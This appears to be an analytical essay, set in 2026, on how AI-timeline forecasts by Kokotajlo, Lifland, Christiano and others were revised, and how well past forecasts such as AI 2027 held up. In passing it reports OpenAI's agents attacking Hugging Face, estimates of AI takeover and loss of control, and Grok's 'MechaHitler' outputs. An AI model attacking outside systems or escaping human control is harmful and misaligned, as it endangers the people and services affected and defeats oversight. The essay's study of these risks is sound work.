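| January 2026 | December 2030: top-expert-dominating AI | January 2035: top-expert-dominating AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029: the same | About mid-2033: the same |
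| August 2026 | End of 2028: superhuman AI researcher | |
| November 2026 | During 2027: superhuman AI researcher | During 2027: superhuman AI researcher |

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The project treats "AGI" in these statements as roughly equivalent to top-expert-dominating AI. A superhuman AI researcher is an easier milestone because it only has to excel at AI research, so the last two rows make the change since April look bigger than it was. The point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out, could come before or after AGI. Kokotajlo's first two figures are reconstructions, since at the time he gave only a 30% chance by 2040 and then a 40% chance.

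The project records no reason for Kokotajlo's largest jump, from about 2050 to 2030, although it came in the year OpenAI released GPT-3. Lifland's reasons are better documented. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were likely to hold them whatever the evidence. A year later he admitted that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one made up of mathematics problems and the other of exam questions. Not every revision follows from new evidence about AI. By his own account, for instance, Lifland revised his timeline again in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines.

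Kokotajlo began to lengthen his timeline in February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out. Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him with an argument that starts from the date when AI will max out a research engineering benchmark and adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland lengthened his own timeline in July, after critics had found mistakes in the group's forecasting model and a METR trial had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Kokotajlo later moved his forecast again, to the end of 2029, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and by November he thought events were running somewhat slower than his scenario.

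The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. It attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That estimate proved inaccurate within a year.

Newspapers then made the retreat look larger than it was. *The Guardian* and others reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, but they compared the old scenario's most likely single year with medians from the new model, and some of them attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. A most likely year and a median can be far apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is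 the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and it had since moved by about two and a half years. His co-authors' medians at publication were mostly later than his, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast.

The group reversed direction in April 2026 and moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and METR had improved its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite the sudden popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months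 after its release.

These dates are very sensitive to the doubling time. A milestone ten doublings away would take 55 months at 5.5 months per doubling, but only 40 at 4. Kokotajlo had also decided that a third of the time horizon would be enough, which removes about 1.6 doublings and cuts the wait to 34 months, so two modest changes of judgment can move a forecast by almost two years.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group's forecasts had shortened only slightly. The group was somewhat more confident in them because it had found better ways of estimating when coding would be automated. Less than three months later, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and the group revised all its forecasts.

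Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In *AI 2027*, progress reaches that speed in about April 2027, so by this measure events were five months ahead of a scenario the group had described for most of a year as too fast. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of the update's contributors now have medians in 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, but some have later medians for top-expert-dominating AI. Kokotajlo reacted on X, writing that he felt afraid, sad and angry, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update.

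### Alarm spreads in 2026

Concern had been growing for months before METR's report. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the leaders of several companies called for a slowdown in September. On September 2, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* on a survey of current and former US officials, nearly half of whom serve or have served in the Defense Department. Dozens of them saw at least a 10% chance that humans will lose control of AI. Without an earlier survey of the same people, we can't tell how much their views had changed, but few officials would have volunteered such an estimate in early 2025.

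After METR's report, many other people revised their dates. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that enormous changes might come "within months rather than years", and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) he says an interview with Paul Christiano pushed him further in that direction.

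Karthik Tadepalli, however, published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less and less comfortable with it, and by November 22 thought people were changing their views too quickly. The LEAP panel, a larger and more typical group of experts, had raised its rating of AI's importance only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The institute has not yet published anything on how METR's report affected the panel.

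### Changing the date or the outcome

P(doom) depends partly on how soon superintelligence arrives, so a person's estimate for a given year can rise because they expect it sooner, even if they have learned nothing new about alignment. Much of the alarm in 2026 came from these shorter timelines.

In 2024 Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that there was a 70% chance AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. His forecast for the arrival of advanced AI has since moved from 2027 to 2030 and most of the way back to 2027, but in November 2026 he still said people would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially.

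**Paul Christiano** has also changed his mind mainly about timing. In October 2023 he told Patel's podcast that there was a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. On the same podcast in November 2026, he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. The milestones differ, but not by enough to explain that change. His estimate of the danger looks much more stable. In 2023 he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and Mowshowitz now puts Christiano's estimate of the chance of disaster at 50% if development continues at full speed.

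Between September and November, his estimate of the risk of losing control within a year rose from 4% to nearer 10%. His advice also became blunter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he said that companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now" and wait until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion. Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

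**Geoffrey Hinton** changed his views on both timing and risk in 2023. Until early that year he thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That spring he left Google, shortened his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, and began to warn that AI might take over. He had come to believe that digital minds have a basic advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a program can each learn something different and share it at once. In December 2024 he raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction within 30 years from 10% to 10–20%, and press reports still gave that range in September 2026. He may not have changed it since because he had expected the rapid progress of those two years, or because he treats it as a rough guess and has not recalculated it.

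**Yoshua Bengio**, who gave similar warnings in 2023, told *Fortune* in January 2026 that his optimism about the outcome had risen "by a big margin" because he thought his non-profit, LawZero, was on the way to a technical solution. He did not say that superintelligence was any further off.

**Sam Altman** has changed direction twice. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" and described the prosperity it would bring. *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, was more optimistic still. In September 2026 he backed a slowdown and delayed OpenAI's sale of shares. He has not published probabilities, so readers cannot tell how much his private expectations changed and how much he was addressing different audiences,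 such as regulators and investors.

**Gary Marcus** has consistently doubted that AGI is near. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that it would not arrive by 2029. After *AI 2027* came out, he wrote in a passage quoted by the newsletter *AI Forecasting* that he highly doubted AGI would arrive in three years but could not "absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10". In 2026 he still told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He worries about AI a good deal and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but his concern has never depended on superintelligence being close.

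**Dwarkesh Patel** started from a similar doubt but came to expect faster progress. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person does by 2032, and argued that without this ability it could not replace most office workers. In November 2026 he defended the same criticism of current models but expected superintelligence by 2030.

### What a rational revision looks like

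A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction in which the next piece of news will move them, on average. If they expect it to raise their probability, they already have a reason to raise it. Today's probability therefore has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(today) = Σ P(news) × P(event, given that news)

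Someone who gives a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030 might see equal chances of being at 30% or 10% in a year, since those average to 20%. They could also expect an 80% chance of falling to 15% and a 20% chance of rising to 40%, because 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 is also 20. On those odds, most forecasters would lower their estimates slightly and a few would raise them sharply, and all of them could be behaving sensibly.

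Median dates are harder to judge than probabilities because they tend to drift later as time passes. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is about 6.6 years. A year later, if AGI has not arrived and nothing else has changed, the median wait is still 6.6 years, so the median date is a year later. Some of the lengthening in 2025 would therefore have happened without any disappointing news. But Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months after *AI 2027*, and the passage of time can explain less than one year of that shift.

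Between 2021 and April 2025 Lifland shortened his forecast five times in a row. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. More likely, he gave each piece of evidence too little weight and had to correct for it later. His own account supports this, since he had discounted other people's short timelines and underestimated progress on benchmarks. Other forecasters seem to have made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months nearly everyone outside the AI companies' leadership, himself included, had expected too little progress.

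One run cannot prove under-reaction, though. Among 50 rational forecasters, about three would make five moves in a row in the same direction by luck, and those are the ones people would notice. Many forecasters moving together adds little evidence, because they were all reacting to the same few models and reports. If superintelligence is coming by 2030, a forecaster who starts at 20% has to end at 100%, so most of their moves will probably be upward even if each move was the right response to what they knew.

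The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out that if a rational forecaster starts at probability p and updates until the question is settled, the squares of the changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a 20% forecast, that is 0.16. A ten-point move contributes 0.01, so a forecaster who only moved ten points at a time would make about 16 moves, on average, before reaching 0% or 100%. Someone who makes many more is probably overreacting to noise. But the rule holds on average over many settled questions, so it is hard to apply to superintelligence, which is a single question that is still unsettled.

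Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November updates were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. Anyone who expected its report to confirm the companies' accounts should have updated before it came out. He also worries that some people have now overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

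The AI Futures Project can reasonably answer that METR's finding surprised it, because even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. A surprise that big justifies a big revision, but it also suggests that the model's forecast was overconfident, particularly as Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain in April and the group had treated the figure as inflated. Whether November's revision was the right size depends on the accuracy of METR's estimate, and the evidence behind it is mostly redacted. By the end of 2027 every forecast for that year will have moved to 0% or 100%, so anyone who gives even odds today should expect to move 50 percentage points, up or down, within 13 months.

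## Whose forecasts have held up

Many older forecasts can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores, mathematical ability and revenue, while several company leaders expected too much too soon. People who correctly predicted what AI could do often misjudged how society would respond.

### The past 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly expected progress a little too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

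| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
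| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel were higher than most people's but still much too low. He says he assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to the old trend. He also says he thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year gives 20% two years later, while doubling each year gives 40%.

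Forecasters have erred in both directions. Todd now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Mathematicians also misjudged AI's progress. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet in March 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

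### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

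By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
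| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the other group did (8.6 ÷ 2.3). A reader who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but that is far too strong. All four results came from large language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

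Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology in general, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate.

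Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored the rules. But the result is still a reason for caution about expert forecasts of AI, where extending a trend has often worked better than expert judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The experts' lower error in forecasting AI benchmarks therefore gives little support to their higher estimate of extinction risk.

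### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

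| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking problems | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
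| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but public concern was less than a third of what they expected. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast, even though they were unusually excited and worried about AI. OpenAI also raised its risk rating from medium to high for the possibility that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. The forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

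Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Someone can have a long timeline because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things, rather than because they expect low scores, so one year of results is a poor way to choose between the two views.

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 show the same gap between tests and practical work. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. At those odds, AI would manage about five of the ten. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), it had probably managed three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical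 Olympiad. It had arguably managed one of the harder ones, writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

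### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described popular chatbots, models that reason step by step, $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports to China, all of which followed. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, but Williams, who is sceptical of short timelines, also thinks the scenario held up surprisingly well.

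The forecast underestimated some developments and overestimated others. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into rival ideological territories, but a member of the *AI 2027* team, quoted in Second Thoughts, acknowledged that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

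*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and is easier to grade because it contains more numbers.

| What the scenario depicts | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October 2025 | Too fast |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
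| It earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion | Much too slow |
| It is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The leader was 0–2 months ahead | Lead too long |
| China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August | Too fast |
| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in about April 2027 | Reached by November 2026 | Too slow |

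The AI Futures Project converts the quantitative predictions in its AI 2027 scenario into a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For example, the scenario has a company's value rise from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI took about six, so the pace for that prediction was roughly a third. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

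These totals depend on how the team averages the predictions. Nearly half of the February predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each subject first to keep it from dominating. A plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75%. The pace for time horizons was 66% when compared with the graph the team originally published, which contained an error, and 104% when compared with a corrected version.

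A scenario also describes a single course of events instead of assigning probabilities to many. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main events but had to invent details it thought improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI in the story develops. Whether such details turn out right or wrong is therefore weak evidence of how well the team forecasts.

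### Predictions that came too early

Some of the best-known predictions by company leaders have missed their dates. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small independent site AI Forecast Ledger, counts five settled forecasts, and only the one predicting an Olympiad gold medal came true.

| Who | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 |
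| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 |

Amodei's prediction fits Todd's rule. It was wrong in 2025, but by mid-2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many software companies, as even Arvind Narayanan accepts. Altman's prediction is hard to call a clear failure, because Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Altman also wrote in June 2025 that AI would begin to work out new insights in 2026, and it has done so this year in mathematics.

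Musk has been less reliable. Nothing close to his 2025 prediction has happened, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his newer date for AGI as the end of 2026, which is less than a month away. Hinton made a different mistake. He inferred what would happen to a profession from what a model could do, a step that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. AI did become good at reading many scans, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals still train them.

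How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on when someone checks it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In early 2026, *How did Leo do* called this his clearest miss, because the best figure then was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, so he was about right unless the forecast required one company to reach that figure alone. He was more clearly wrong to expect openly available models to fall far behind, since the best Chinese ones trail by only a few months.

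### The sceptics' predictions

Gary Marcus's forecasts have held up better on AI agents than on deep learning progress or mathematics. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall looks wrong. In July 2025, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt predicted advances in mathematics similar to this year's, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that AI agents would be heavily hyped and stay unreliable outside narrow uses. That was reasonably accurate, and close to what *AI 2027* describes for the same months.

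Marcus's $100,000 offer to Musk is still open. He named five tasks and predicted that AI would manage no more than two of them by 2029. One was turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which AI now does routinely. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which AI cannot do. The results so far support his doubts about physical work much better than his doubts about reasoning.

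Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer predictions with dates. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Equalling them would not refute the prediction, but the prediction has gone from safe to doubtful in about 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor also joined three *AI 2027* authors in predicting that AI would not be making scientific discoveries on its own by early 2029, and that prediction counts against both teams.

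The main forecast of *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will change the economy slowly, fits the data so far. But *AI 2027* puts its greatest upheavals in 2027 and later, so an ordinary economy in 2026 is roughly what both predicted. The next two years will be a much better test of the two forecasts.

### Picking winners after the fact

When many people make predictions, some will look brilliant by luck. Suppose 200 people each write a scenario, and each has a 2% chance of being impressively right without any special insight. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is:

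1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

On average, four scenarios would succeed this way, and those are the ones people would still be reading. Williams compares Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, one person's best-known success, with the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad, one of a large group's worst failures.

A fairer test is to choose a forecaster first and then see how their later forecasts turn out. Kokotajlo passes a version of this test, because his 2021 scenario had made him well known before *AI 2027* appeared, and *AI 2027* has also held up fairly well. But both scenarios assumed that larger models and more training would keep working, so they are not independent successes. He has also had large misses. He lengthened his timeline shortly before progress sped up and, as Lifland and colleagues admit, their model did not predict the acceleration at Anthropic.

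Another safeguard is to publish every prediction along with its result. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 48% fully right. That rate would be excellent for long shots and poor for safe bets, so it can't be judged without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand. AI Forecast Ledger is skewed towards misses, because it looks for the loudest predictions, and bold claims with early deadlines tend to fail.

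### What a good record is worth

The evidence justifies trusting people with short timelines more than before about what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. Their benchmark forecasts were closer, and their errors on revenue were usually underestimates. The case is weaker for later dates, because a mistake about the rate of progress causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast is. If progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, an event forecast for one year ahead comes four months late, and one forecast for six years ahead comes two years late.

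Success in forecasting benchmarks is much less useful for predicting social effects. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it, and Epoch's forecasters made the same mistake. Even AI revenue is a poor guide to AI's effect on the wider economy. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* finds that this revenue is only around a thousandth the size of the world economy, so it could grow very quickly for some time before the effect showed up clearly in national statistics.

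Forecasting skill also may not carry over from one kind of question to another. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled forecasts, which generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander notes that researchers don't yet know how far the success of AI forecasters extends to conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Whether superintelligence would be safe is one of these questions, since it depends on superintelligence being built, which hasn't happened yet.

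No forecast about the safety of superintelligence has resolved, and humanity's survival would do little to show which forecasters were right. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years and one who gives 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first forecaster's share of that trust should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both considered survival likely.

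Predictions about how weaker AI will behave are easier to check. *AI 2027* predicted that no AI product in 2025 would misbehave as badly as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as only a possible counterexample, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. But the doom view is about AI that people could not correct, and even a perfect record on weaker, correctable AI would not show skill at predicting how that AI would behave.
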